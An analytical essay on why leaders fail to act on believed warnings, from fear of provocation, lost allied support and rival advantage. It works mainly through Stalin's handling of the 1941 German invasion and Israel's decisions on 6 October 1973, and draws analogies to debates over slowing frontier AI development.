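# Fear of provocation and rival advantage as reasons leaders do not act on warnings: 1941, 1973 and AI

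## Why a believed warning may still not be acted on

Leaders of governments and companies sometimes believe a warning, or half believe it, and still do not act because the response looks too dangerous or too expensive. In 1941, Joseph Stalin had reports of a coming German invasion but avoided defensive steps that might provoke Hitler. On 6 October 1973, Golda Meir's government in Israel expected an attack within hours and decided not to strike first. There is similar reasoning in the 2026 dispute over slowing the development of artificial intelligence, where one objection is that a rival company, or China, would pull ahead.

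Warnings about AI are usually about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Such a warning is a judgement that training or releasing the next one is likely to cause serious harm without some change of course. Acting on it could mean delaying a training run or a release, or passing regulation.

### Disbelief and cost

Disbelief and fear of the consequences of acting can stop a warning at different points between an enemy's action and a leader's decision. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes four steps that the strategy scholar Thomas Mahnken identified. Intelligence services either notice an enemy's action or miss it. Analysts then interpret the information correctly or incorrectly. Decision-makers receive this interpretation and choose whether to act, and those who act may still choose the wrong action. Either analysts or leaders may disbelieve a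 warning, but fear of the consequences mostly affects leaders, who have to order the response and answer for it.

In some cases, leaders fail to act almost entirely because they do not believe the warning. American and British intelligence services warned their governments of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months before the invasion of February 2022. The invasion still caught Germany and France off guard because, on Copple's account, they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

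In most cases, belief and the decision to act are hard to separate, because a leader who expects acting on a warning to be ruinous has a motive to find the warning weak. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), an article on why intelligence failures recur, the American political scientist Richard Betts cites work by John Steinbruner suggesting that uncertainty leads decision-makers to deny that their values conflict. Someone who wants both calm relations with a neighbor and an army ready for war can avoid choosing between them by deciding that the neighbor means no harm.

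Leaders also ask for more proof when the response would be more disruptive. A one-in-ten chance of attack may be enough for a leader to cancel leave, but the same leader may want near certainty before calling up most of the country's reservists. A leader who says "the evidence isn't strong enough" is therefore judging both the evidence and how disruptive the response would be, and a historian reading the minutes decades later cannot easily separate the two.

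Copple thinks it is a mistake to demand near certainty before acting, because certainty rarely arrives in time. US officers at one planning session Copple attended argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as an unambiguous warning and never agreed. Husband Kimmel and Walter Short, the two American commanders in Hawaii in 1941, had several signs that Japan was preparing for war but waited for more information.

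Even with the archives open, researchers can disagree about where a warning failed, as they do over the Tet Offensive of 1968, a large Communist attack across South Vietnam. Copple, drawing on other scholars, writes that US intelligence produced unambiguous warning of the attack, but that the president and the Defense Department largely failed to recognize it because they were pursuing other policies. A 2026 Hoover Institution paper on strategic surprise places the failure earlier, with analysts who saw evidence of a buildup but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday.

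### Three costs of acting

Leaders who believe a warning may still fear that acting on it will do harm. One such fear is provocation, in which a defensive or precautionary step leads the other side to attack when it otherwise would not have. Stalin is the standard example. *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) describes him as having abundant warning of German designs on the Soviet Union and believing that he could avert an attack by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures.

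Leaders who believe a warning may still not act first, because an ally or other third party might then withhold help. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, finds that attacking in anticipation of an enemy's attack usually does significant political harm abroad, especially when the threat does not look dire to other countries. That harm can outweigh a considerable military advantage, and RAND's example is Israel's decision not to attack Egypt preemptively in October 1973. Part of the difficulty is that a successful first strike prevents the attack that would have justified it, so the ally sees only who fired first.

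Rival advantage is what a competitor gains when one side slows down or stops because of a warning. The competitor need not be the source of the danger. An older dispute of this sort concerned the hydrogen bomb, which its developers called "the super". According to *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), opponents of a crash program thought the American margin of safety was large enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Supporters disagreed: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The example is imperfect because the Soviet Union was both the competitor and the country Americans feared. With AI, the danger may lie in the model a company is itself training, while the benefit of its stopping goes to a competitor. Regulation that binds every developer in one country removes the advantage of domestic rivals but not that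 of foreign ones.

The reason to keep these costs separate is that they bear differently on the danger itself. Let $p$ be the probability of the harm if the leader does nothing and $q$ the probability if the leader acts. Let $H$ and $H'$ be the size of the harm in each case, and $C$ everything else that acting costs. Then the leader should act if

$$qH' + C < pH.$$

Someone who disbelieves the warning sets $p$ near zero, so almost any $C$ is enough reason not to act. Someone who fears provocation thinks $q$ is larger than $p$, meaning that the precaution makes the warned-of event more likely. Lost support and rival advantage do not have that effect. Lost support mostly raises $H'$, because the country may have to fight without help, and rival advantage adds to $C$. If acting lowers the probability of a disaster and does not make it worse, a large enough disaster outweighs any fixed $C$. But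 if acting could provoke the disaster, a larger one can be a stronger reason not to act.

Preparing for war can be worthwhile even if it provokes the enemy, because it can reduce the damage. A leader who considers only the risk of provocation overlooks this benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mobilizing an army raises the chance of war from 50% to 60% but cuts the losses if war comes from 100 to 70. Expected losses fall from 50 to 42, so mobilizing is worthwhile if its other drawbacks amount to less than 8.

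In a stronger version of the rival-advantage argument, the rival is also more careless, so slowing down makes the disaster more likely too. This version requires evidence about the rival's conduct as well as about who is ahead.

### Mobilization, preemption and the security dilemma

Acting on a military warning can mean any of several steps, some of which look much more dangerous to the other side than others. Mobilization means calling up reserves and moving forces to war positions. It involves no attack, and a government can reverse it at some expense. It also takes time. Copple writes that before 1973, Israel assumed it would get 48 hours of clear warning in which to call up its reservists and transport them to the border.

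In a preemptive strike, the attacker believes the other side is about to attack and strikes first. RAND's archetype is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which began the Six-Day War, and its study describes such attacks as quite rare. In a preventive war, the threat is less immediate, but the attacker expects the balance of forces to shift against it and would rather fight now than later. RAND's examples are Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense but usually does not accept preventive ones. Public usage is looser; the 2002 US National Security Strategy, for example, applied "preemptive" to threats that were far from imminent.

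A warning of imminent attack affects decisions about mobilization and preemption. According to RAND, a government considering either kind of first strike has to estimate how certain the enemy is to attack anyway and how much better off it would be if it struck first. The certainty of attack matters most to a government that fears provocation, because its actions can do little to provoke an enemy that has already decided to attack.

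Mobilization meant only for defense can still provoke other states because of the security dilemma, which Jervis defines as a situation in which many of the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. This problem is small within a country, where people can protect themselves without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. Between states, the equipment and movements used for defense can very often be used for attack too.

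Jervis's example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid another country's coast, cut its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued to the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to taking Berlin. Jervis considers Grey half right. Germany did mean its navy as an instrument against Britain, but German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet, which the British tended to overlook.

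The severity of the dilemma depends mainly on how much a state would lose by holding back while the other side does not. A state that can survive a first blow can wait for clearer evidence of a threat before reacting. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics and could take disturbances on the Continent fairly calmly, since it would have time to stop an aggressor after the aggressor's intentions became clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and no such margin, so it involved itself in every dispute, and threatened its neighbors by doing so. Both camps in the hydrogen bomb dispute were likewise estimating how far behind the United States could safely be.

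*The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's article, gives as its main lesson that states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. But if the other side is set on conquest, restraint does not reassure it and may only leave the victim unready. A leader deciding whether to mobilize has to judge which kind of opponent he faces, usually on poor evidence.

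Competition with a rival can also distort which options leaders consider. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if only Britain built a railway, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that the balance favored building. He never mentioned the case in which neither country built, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. People who argue that slowing AI development would hand the lead to a rival leave the same gap if they don't check whether both could slow down, even if the answer turns out to be no.

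### What research on warning and response has found

Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* attributes major failures of attack warning primarily to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and only secondarily to analysts who miss the relevant data. Much of the other writing on surprise attack asks how to collect and analyze intelligence better. If Betts is right, reorganizing the intelligence services will not solve the problem, and some reforms will create new ones. Betts gives two cases in which a rule that corrected one mistake would have encouraged the other. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, a Senate committee found, American decision-makers relied on the latest raw reports at the expense of refined analysis. In the October war of 1973, the failure was largely the reverse, as officials disregarded warning signs because they contradicted the finished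 analysis.

Betts's *Surprise Attack* covers the German offensive in the West, the invasion of the Soviet Union, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He concludes that such attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings they get. But "disbelief" does not fit his own account of Stalin well. In that account, Stalin thought he could avert an attack by not provoking it, so he considered the threat real and had a theory, perhaps a bad one, about what would set it off. Betts's finding that leaders hear warnings and fail to respond can hold even if disbelief is not always the reason.

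Newer literature also tends to group disbelieving a warning with failing to act on it. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) grades warnings on the quality of the analysis, how well the message is communicated, and how receptive decision-makers are and how they respond. The last criterion covers leaders who are too busy, distrust the person warning them, or have political motives for discarding the message. More usefully, the paper treats response as a matter of degree, so a warning that leads to partial preparation is neither a success nor a complete failure. For example, a government can call up some of its reserves, or an AI company can hold back a release while it continues training.

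*The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997), a report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, focuses more on the difficulty of responding. It concerns crises that develop slowly enough for outsiders to head them off. George and Holl note that specialists agree preventive action has little chance without early warning. But early warning does not by itself produce action, partly because a leader who accepts a warning then has to decide what to do about it, and the options may be expensive, unpopular at home or unlikely to work. Even a leader who fully believes the warning may then want to put the decision off, because the drawbacks of acting are immediate and the crisis might still fade without intervention.

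### When not acting is the right decision

Not acting on a warning is not always a mistake. *Analysis, War, and Decision* repeats a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues came to him year after year with predictions of war, and he reputedly boasted that he had denied it each time and been wrong only twice. The two misses were presumably the world wars, so a count of correct calls is a poor way to judge him. Still, he was right in the other years, and a government that mobilized at every alarm would spend heavily, frighten its neighbors and lose credibility.

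A false alarm can cost a leader credibility and make a later, correct warning less persuasive. Betts reports that Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost standing in arguments with intelligence officers and could not persuade his colleagues later, when he was right. Betts's source is a personal communication from another scholar, Michael Handel, which is thin evidence for such a specific claim, though the claim is plausible.

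False alarms are also hard to identify. If analysts predict an attack and the attacker calls it off because surprise is lost, the analysts look foolish for a prediction that seems wrong. The historian Avi Shlaim made this point about the 1973 war, and it also applies to an AI company that prevents an accident by delaying a release. Some warnings recorded as false alarms were therefore successful, but how many is unknown.

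Hindsight biases judgement the other way in the famous cases, because everyone knows how they ended. Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, ask whether decision-makers should have been surprised, which is a better question than whether they were. The same test applies to the harm a leader fears from acting. The size of the risk of provoking Hitler depended partly on whether he would have invaded whatever the Soviet army did. But Stalin's decision should be judged by whether he had good grounds in June 1941 to think that the army's actions would make a difference.

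## The Soviet record: Stalin and the German attack of 1941

Germany and the Soviet Union signed a nonaggression pact in August 1939. Over the next year the Soviet Union annexed eastern Poland and the Baltic states, and sent Germany grain and oil in exchange for machine tools and weapons. Germany conquered France in the summer of 1940, sooner than Moscow had expected. It could now turn its army east, where the two countries shared a border. On 22 June 1941 Germany attacked across that border with at least three million men.

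By one count, given in Steury's (2006) review of *What Stalin Knew*, Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings by then. In that book, the retired CIA officer David Murphy uses published collections of Soviet documents to reconstruct what intelligence reached Stalin. Many of the reports and orders survive, as does the log of visitors to his office, but accounts of what people said to him there come mostly from memoirs, above all those of Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the General Staff. *An Autobiographical Pact* (Roberts, 2014) explains why Zhukov's memoirs need to be read with care. He wrote them partly to answer critics who had accused him of failing to prepare for the invasion, and he set down decades-old conversations as if word for word. Soviet censors then cut and changed the text.

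### Warnings with conflicting dates

Soviet state security had two agents in Germany, "Starshina" at air force headquarters and "Korsikanets" in the economics ministry. According to Hill's *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?* (2010), Starshina reported at the end of April 1941 that Germany had firmly decided to attack. Neither agent could give a firm date, and the dates that other sources gave kept changing. The first five entries in the table come from Burden's *An Analysis of why Stalin is to Blame for the German Invasion*, a student essay that draws on the main specialist works. The sixth comes from Tomsinov (2025), a study of the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky, and the last from the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian list of archival documents.

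| Date of report | Who sent it | When the attack would come |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 1940 | Soviet military intelligence | March 1941 |
| 9 March 1941 | Soviet military intelligence | April or May |
| 20 March | Soviet military intelligence | 15 May to 15 June |
| 5 May | Richard Sorge, agent in Tokyo | mid-June |
| 15 May | Sorge | 20 to 22 June |
| 16 June | an agent in Berlin | 22 to 25 June |
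| 20 June | an agent in Sofia | 21 or 22 June |

By 21 June 1941, 14 specific dates that agents had given for the German attack had passed, according to the historian Stephen Kotkin's 2017 essay *When Stalin Faced Hitler* (reposted by the Greek site Anixneuseis). Each missed date made the agents look less reliable. It also brought Stalin closer to being safe until 1942, because Hitler could not finish a campaign before winter if he started too late in the year.

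Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, added to the confusion by attaching a comment to the 20 March report that told readers to treat talk of unavoidable war that spring as British or German disinformation. By 5 May he was counting 103 to 107 German divisions facing the Soviet Union and expecting more. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth and lost the job. Steury notes that Golikov prospered, while the regime had Proskurov shot in October 1941.

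Soviet intelligence also underestimated the German threat. In June it estimated that 120 to 122 German divisions faced the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 faced Britain. Kotkin writes that about 200 divisions stood on the Soviet border. The Soviet figures made the German army look evenly divided between two enemies, which fitted Stalin's belief that Hitler would finish with Britain first.

Diplomats passed on warnings selectively too. Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador to Moscow, was in London on 21 June and told the Soviet ambassador there, Ivan Maisky, that he had expected an attack the next day but that Hitler had apparently put it off until the 29th. Tomsinov found that Maisky's detailed telegram on the conversation gave only the later date and called an attack very unlikely. Maisky sent it at 11 a.m. on 22 June, several hours after the invasion began.

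### A first strike rejected, a build-up concealed

In mid-May, Zhukov and the defense commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, drew up a plan to attack first. The Red Army would strike the German forces southeast of Warsaw and, if that went well, seize Poland and East Prussia and encircle the German armies further north. They reasoned that Germany, with its army fully mobilized and its supply services in place, could attack before the Soviet Union had deployed. The surviving document is undated and unsigned, according to Military Review's *About "Zhukov's Plan" of May 15, 1941*, though historians usually date it to 15 May.

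It is unclear whether Stalin read the plan. Murphy believes that he never saw it but had rejected the idea on 12 May, when the two men raised it. Zhukov reportedly testified after the war that Stalin had rejected a first strike "in fairly sharp terms" before seeing any plan. This account rests on Zhukov's memory, and even the full version of his memoirs omits the plan. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky thinks Stalin was right to refuse, because the deployment would have taken until at least the end of July. The writer Viktor Suvorov, a former Soviet staff officer, claims that Hitler only just forestalled a Soviet invasion. Gorodetsky rejects this, and Steury notes that few historians would call the Red Army ready for such an offensive.

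Stalin allowed a partial build-up, as long as the Germans would not see it as mobilization. In late April and early May he approved moving troops west from the Far East and Trans-Baikal districts, and to a lesser extent from the Urals and Siberia. In early June the army used "large-scale wargames" as cover for bringing existing divisions closer to full strength. By 22 June it had about 2.9 million men in the west, while the mobilization plan called for 6.5 million.

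Concealing the build-up limited what it could achieve. Fortifications along the new border needed garrisons, which would have been mostly reservists. Hill points out that the government could not have passed off such a large call-up as an exercise, so it judged the call-up too provocative. The army's second line also stood too far back to support the first, which Hill attributes partly to the same caution and partly to an overestimate of Soviet transport.

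### Reassuring Berlin

On 14 June, Soviet newspapers printed a statement by the news agency TASS denying that Germany was massing troops to attack the Soviet Union or that the Soviet Union was preparing for war with Germany. The statement would have reassured Soviet readers at a bad moment, but it also gave Berlin an opportunity to agree. That same day Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign commissar, spent about 45 minutes with the German ambassador, Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, who had received the text the evening before. Vyshinsky reported that Schulenburg did not mention it. Tomsinov thinks Vyshinsky had called Schulenburg in mainly to hear the German reaction. If so, the silence was informative, but it did not change the orders on the border.

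Under those orders, Soviet aircraft had to stay at least six miles from the frontier, and ground troops could not take up their firing positions. A commander whose men returned German fire risked execution. Beria, the head of the secret police, had an assassin organize a strike force to deal with any border incident that might serve as an excuse for war. Meanwhile, German reconnaissance planes photographed airfields, fortifications and supply routes deep inside Soviet territory. According to Zhukov's memoirs, Stalin even let in German teams who claimed to be looking for graves from the First World War.

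Murphy considers the tolerance of these flights probably Stalin's worst single mistake between the summer of 1940 and the invasion. Fear of provocation was one motive, but Kotkin also describes Stalin's tolerance of the flights, together with guided German visits to aircraft and tank factories, as an attempt to frighten Hitler with the size of the Red Army. The policy was meant to show the Germans that the Soviet Union was strong and did not want to fight, but it also let them see where to bomb.

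### The night of 21–22 June

At about 2 p.m. on Saturday 21 June, Stalin telephoned Ivan Tyulenev, commander of the Moscow Military District, and told him to bring the city's air defenses to 75 percent of readiness. At 5 p.m. he ordered local party secretaries in Moscow to stay at their posts. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign commissar, entered Stalin's office at 6:27 p.m., and a larger group including Timoshenko and Beria followed at 7:05. They decided nothing important, and most of them left about an hour later.

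The visitor log records these times but not what anyone said. Kotkin and Tomsinov even disagree about who two of the visitors were. Kotkin describes "Safonov" as a lawyer responsible for military courts, while Tomsinov says he headed the defense committee's mobilization planning. Kotkin infers that the men discussed the signs of war and Stalin's dread of provocation, while Tomsinov infers that they began with the arms industry.

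Zhukov then phoned to report that a German soldier had crossed the border and was warning of an invasion within hours. Stalin summoned him and Timoshenko, and they arrived at 8:50 p.m. with a draft order. They apparently pressed for general mobilization. Stalin asked whether German generals might have sent the deserter to provoke a conflict. Timoshenko said that he believed the man and, after a silence, suggested putting the western border troops on high alert. This dialogue rests on later recollection. Zhukov also recalled later that the two generals did not press harder because anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong might have been sent straight to Beria.

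While they argued, Molotov went out to see Schulenburg at 9:30. He protested the overflights and asked why German embassy staff were leaving and why Germany had not published the TASS statement. Schulenburg replied that Berlin told him nothing.

Accounts differ on what Stalin changed in the draft of Directive Number 1. In Kotkin's account, he largely gave in, and the generals even got him to drop a passage telling commanders to meet any attacking Germans and try to settle the conflict. In another, he refused to let the forward troops man their border positions and substituted a warning about provocations. The text of the order doesn't entirely fit either account. It warned of a possible surprise attack on 22 or 23 June, and ordered the troops to occupy the border fortifications secretly during the night and to disperse and camouflage aircraft before dawn. But it also included the sentence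 "The task of our forces is to refrain from any kind of provocative action," and prohibited further measures without specific instructions.

The version of this order that the Western district passed on put units on combat readiness without calling up additional assigned personnel, according to the rough translation that Orlova Center reproduces. Kotkin therefore goes too far in calling it an order for full-scale mobilization. Hill dates the order for full mobilization to 22 June, after the attack had begun. Stalin had approved an alert but still withheld mobilization, in the terms used for 1973 and other cases.

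Timoshenko and Zhukov left with the directive at 10:20 p.m. It then had to go through the district headquarters to the armies and on to their units. A telegram from the Baltic district to two of its armies, quoted on the anonymous site *Execute not pardon*, is timed at 2:25 a.m. on 22 June. It ordered troops not to fire on German aircraft until the aircraft began to fight, and to defeat a major attack if one came. By then German advance units, some in Soviet uniforms, were cutting communications behind the border. Most front-line units never received the directive. In Minsk, the commander of the Western district, Dmitry Pavlov, was at a comic operetta that evening and stayed in his box after hearing that the Germans were removing the barbed wire on their side of the border.

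### Why an alert looked dangerous

Russia's mobilization in July 1914 helped turn a Balkan crisis into a European war. Nicholas II ordered general mobilization on 30 July, and Germany demanded that he stop and declared war on 1 August when he did not. Few mobilizations have ended that way, but this one led to the fall of the Russian monarchy within three years. Kotkin writes that general mobilization was "tantamount, in Stalin's mind, to war". One can reasonably infer that Stalin held this view because of 1914, though the surviving record of the evening is too thin to prove it.

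The 1914 precedent was a poor guide in any case. In 1914 the German army had not yet mobilized, and its plans depended on moving faster than Russia. In 1941, as the Soviet generals had written in May, the German army was already mobilized, so a Soviet call-up could not start a race to mobilize.

Stalin had better reasons to want more time. The Red Army had 5.37 million men and 25,000 tanks, but only about 1,800 were advanced heavy tanks, and only a quarter of the air force's planes were modern. His purges had removed thousands of experienced officers. Around half of the officers now serving had finished military school, and one in eight had no military education. Molotov recalled decades later that Stalin did not expect to meet the Germans as equals until 1943.

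He also thought Britain wanted to draw him into its war. Britain was fighting almost alone and would plainly gain from a German attack on someone else, so its warnings looked self-serving even when accurate. Churchill's early warning, for instance, took more than a fortnight to reach Stalin and was exactly what a government hoping for a Soviet-German war would want him to believe. In *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, a review of Gorodetsky's book on the invasion, Haslam (2000) reports Gorodetsky's view that this suspicion became an irrational and finally fatal distraction.

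Stalin's fear of provocation also depended on two beliefs about how a war might start. First, he thought that some German generals were trying to push Hitler into war, and that a shooting incident on the border might give them a pretext. When the attack came, he at first insisted that it could not be Hitler's doing (Mallinson, 2021). Second, he expected an ultimatum before any invasion, perhaps demanding Ukraine, the oil fields of the Caucasus or passage for German troops to the Middle East. He could then accept tolerable terms or prolong the talks until it was too late in the year to attack.

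German deception encouraged this. Agents kept hearing stories about the demands that would follow the build-up, so even good sources reported both an invasion and an ultimatum. Murphy also reprints two letters in which Hitler assures Stalin that the troops in the east are there to avoid British bombing and to hide preparations for invading Britain. Steury finds the letters hard to dismiss, though some historians may doubt that they are genuine.

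Others besides Stalin expected a German ultimatum. On 18 June, Cripps told Maisky that most of the British government thought that within two or three weeks Hitler would make the Soviet Union choose between large concessions and war. Cripps himself expected Hitler to attack without offering a choice. If an ultimatum was coming, the German divisions on the border were there to put pressure on Moscow, and a Soviet alert could have wrecked a negotiation that might otherwise have delayed war by a year.

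### What restraint could still have prevented

On 18 December 1940, Hitler had ordered the armed forces to be ready to crush the Soviet Union in a quick campaign "even before the conclusion of the war against England" (Hitler, 1940, *Operation Barbarossa*). This contradicted the assumption on which Stalin relied most. The German Historical Institute's *Directive No. 21* (1940) also warns of serious political and military harm if anyone discovered the preparations. However, Hitler had not yet set a date, and an order to prepare is not quite a decision to attack, so Soviet conduct over the winter could in principle have influenced his decision.

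There is little sign that fear of a Soviet attack drove the German plan to invade. Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, explained the plan by saying that "we cannot expect them to do us the favor of attacking." Halder would have welcomed a Soviet attack, so fear of one was not his reason for planning the invasion. In 1942, Hitler told the Finnish commander Carl Gustav Mannerheim that he had not known how many tanks the Soviet Union possessed, and that he would have decided to invade even if he had. Hitler was defending himself afterward, but his remark suggests that a better-prepared Red Army would neither have provoked nor deterred him.

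Stalin's restraint also failed to deprive Hitler of a pretext. In the note that Schulenburg delivered at 5:30 a.m. on 22 June, Germany justified the attack by claiming that massed Soviet forces posed an intolerable threat, although Stalin had kept those forces out of their firing positions. Kotkin suggests that Stalin could have undermined this argument by visibly pulling back from the whole frontier or by publicly offering Hitler far-reaching concessions, and reports that Hitler feared such an offer. We can only guess whether such an offer would have stopped him, and either step would have required Stalin to take the initiative instead of waiting for an ultimatum.

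The remaining argument for avoiding provocation is that it could delay the war. Molotov insisted in old age that the war could have started much earlier if the leadership had believed its intelligence and gone onto a war footing. This claim rests on his memory and also serves as his excuse. A conspicuous call-up in May might conceivably have led Hitler to attack a few weeks sooner, but the Red Army would by then have been getting ready. The larger gain would have come from reaching the autumn without war. Cripps thought that 1941 was Hitler's last chance, since the Red Army would be much stronger in 1942. A year's delay would have justified considerable risks, but Hitler also knew that time was against him. By June an attack was already so likely that a precaution could hardly have made it more likely.

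Stalin had no access to Hitler's directive, and through the spring he had some grounds for thinking that Germany had not yet decided to attack. The British government expected a German ultimatum, which suggests his view was reasonable. But by the evening of 21 June, German troops were in their firing positions, embassy staff had been packing for days, and a deserter had disclosed the hour of the attack. By then Stalin had hardly any reason to think that dispersing his own aircraft would provoke a war that could otherwise be avoided.

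### What an earlier alert could have saved

The Germans held every bridge over the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern Carpathians by the time Moscow first ordered a counterattack, several hours after sunrise. *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of a military history of the campaign, describes German troops capturing Soviet soldiers in their barracks and destroying planes on the ground. Within days, the Germans destroyed most of the Soviet tank forces and air power in the border region. Minsk fell on 28 June. By the end of 1941, the Red Army had lost four million soldiers.

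A day or two of warning would have reduced the losses of the first morning. Crews can disperse aircraft in a night, and troops can leave their barracks and guard a bridge in hours. According to Hill, who draws partly on work by the military historian David Glantz, the wish not to provoke Germany kept border units from making even elementary preparations, including basic anti-tank defense. The first morning's losses are the part of the disaster that most clearly resulted from Stalin's caution.

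The larger losses had mostly older causes, and an alert on 20 June would have changed none of them. Many tank units were far below strength and short of fuel and ammunition. The General Staff had placed its forces forward because it planned to fight on the offensive, and it assumed there would be a period of border fighting before the main armies met. The new fortifications were only half built and had about a third of their officers, and Stalin had ordered the old defensive line dismantled to equip them. Zhukov's counteroffensives in the first days exposed more troops to encirclement.

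Historians disagree about how much an earlier alert would have saved. Gorodetsky thinks the Soviet Union could at best have softened the blow. Hill is more hopeful, but about a different policy. He thinks a defensive deployment, with even part of the army ready, would probably have let far more Soviet troops wear the Germans down. Stalin would have had to choose it months earlier, and it would have been hard to reconcile with his claim that the purges and industrialization had made the country strong. Hill adds that the second line may have escaped the fate of the first because it was poorly positioned, so moving more men to the border quickly could have meant losing them too.

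### Fear, disbelief and deception

Murphy blames Stalin alone for the failure because, he argues, the intelligence services had served him well. Steury agrees with the conclusion but thinks Murphy accepts too many reports as warnings. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, were not necessarily related to an invasion. Glantz gives more weight to German deception and to the repeated delays in the attack, which could have encouraged the belief that war was still avoidable that year.

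Gorodetsky sees Stalin as a rational statesman who trusted a sensible-looking deduction, that Hitler would not fight on two fronts, over his own agents. Haslam objects that a level-headed ruler would not have destroyed two-thirds of his officer corps while Hitler was bidding for control of Europe. Stalin had also recalled and executed so many foreign intelligence officers that Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940. Haslam's criticism is hard to answer as a judgement of Stalin's character, but it matters less for explaining his decision on the border, because a suspicious tyrant can still act on a theory about what would start a war.

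Disbelief explains much of Stalin's failure to act on the warnings. On 16 June, he wrote on a report from Starshina that this was "not a 'source'" but a "disinformer". He did not doubt that war was coming, and he moved armies west to prepare for it, but he refused to believe it would start that month. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the historian Kirill Anderson finds it difficult to say whether Stalin believed the war would start later or only hoped so.

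But some of his precautions are hard to explain if he disbelieved the warnings. On 16 June, Molotov urgently asked the London embassy for details of how the British organized bomb shelters, blackouts and the evacuation of civilians. On the 21st, Stalin telephoned an order to raise the readiness of Moscow's air defenses, several hours before he let troops near the border man their positions. The request to London is in the archives, but the account of the telephone call appears to come from Tyulenev's own recollection. Both steps make sense if Stalin thought an attack was possible and was willing to prepare wherever the Germans would not notice.

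Fear of provocation and disbelief in the warnings also reinforced each other. If a deserter might be part of a provocation, his warning became a reason not to act. Hill suggests that after Stalin decided in May against attacking first, further warnings may have made him less willing to face the threat. Hill compares this to cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding beliefs that conflict with one's actions. He offers this as speculation, since no psychologist ever questioned Stalin, but it fits the timing. Soviet appeasement became more blatant in late May and June, as the evidence of an attack grew stronger.

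## The Israeli record: the decisions of 6 October 1973

Unlike Stalin, Israeli prime minister Golda Meir took the final warning seriously. She had about ten hours' notice of the attack by Egypt and Syria on 6 October 1973. She called up reserves that morning but refused to strike first.

Israel opened the 1967 war with a preemptive strike and took the Sinai desert from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. The Suez Canal became the southern front line. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted Sinai back and had concluded that only a limited war would get him serious negotiations. On 12 September 1973, he and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, chose to attack on 6 October, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year.

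The evidence for 6 October is better than for Moscow in 1941 because officials took minutes and the director of Meir's bureau began writing a journal that morning. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* draws on both and is the fullest account of the day.

### The warning and the 08:05 consultation

Meir's military secretary woke her by telephone at 03:50. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had gone to London to meet Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian informant and the son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan said that Egypt and Syria would attack together that evening. He put the chance at 99 percent, allowing one percent for the possibility that Sadat would change his mind.

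The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to strike at once. At 05:40 he asked the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, for permission to bomb airfields in Egypt and Syria, or else Syrian airfields and Egyptian missile batteries. Dayan refused, according to Kipnis's *The October 1973 War* (2023).

At 08:05 Meir met the two men in Tel Aviv, along with a few ministers and the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira. *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), a compilation by the Center for Israel Education (CIE), includes a rough English translation of parts of the minutes. Informants had named dates for a war before, and Meir asked whether this time was different. Zeira said it was, and that both armies were ready, but he still doubted that Sadat would go to war, because Sadat knew he would lose.

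The first decision was how many reservists to call up. Regular troops were only a quarter of the army, and Elazar wanted 200,000 reservists immediately. Calling them up would take 24 hours, and he warned that anyone left out that day would not be ready until Monday morning. Dayan suggested 50,000 to 60,000, with more to follow that evening if needed, because he thought a full call-up would look as if Israel was starting a war. Elazar agreed that people would say so, but he thought calling up 70,000 men would look no better abroad than calling up 200,000, and he would rather win the war and be blamed for starting it.

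Meir sided with Elazar. She said that if there really was a war, Israel should be in the best possible position. The worry about blame applied to both mobilization and a strike, but Meir overrode it only for mobilization, which she could still reverse if Marwan turned out to be wrong.

Sources disagree on how many men Meir called up. CIE's summary gives 200,000, while *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, gives 100,000. Elazar later testified that Dayan had at first held him to a smaller force. Later on the morning of 6 October, Meir told the American ambassador that Israel was avoiding full mobilization, so either the order grew during the day or she was understating it.

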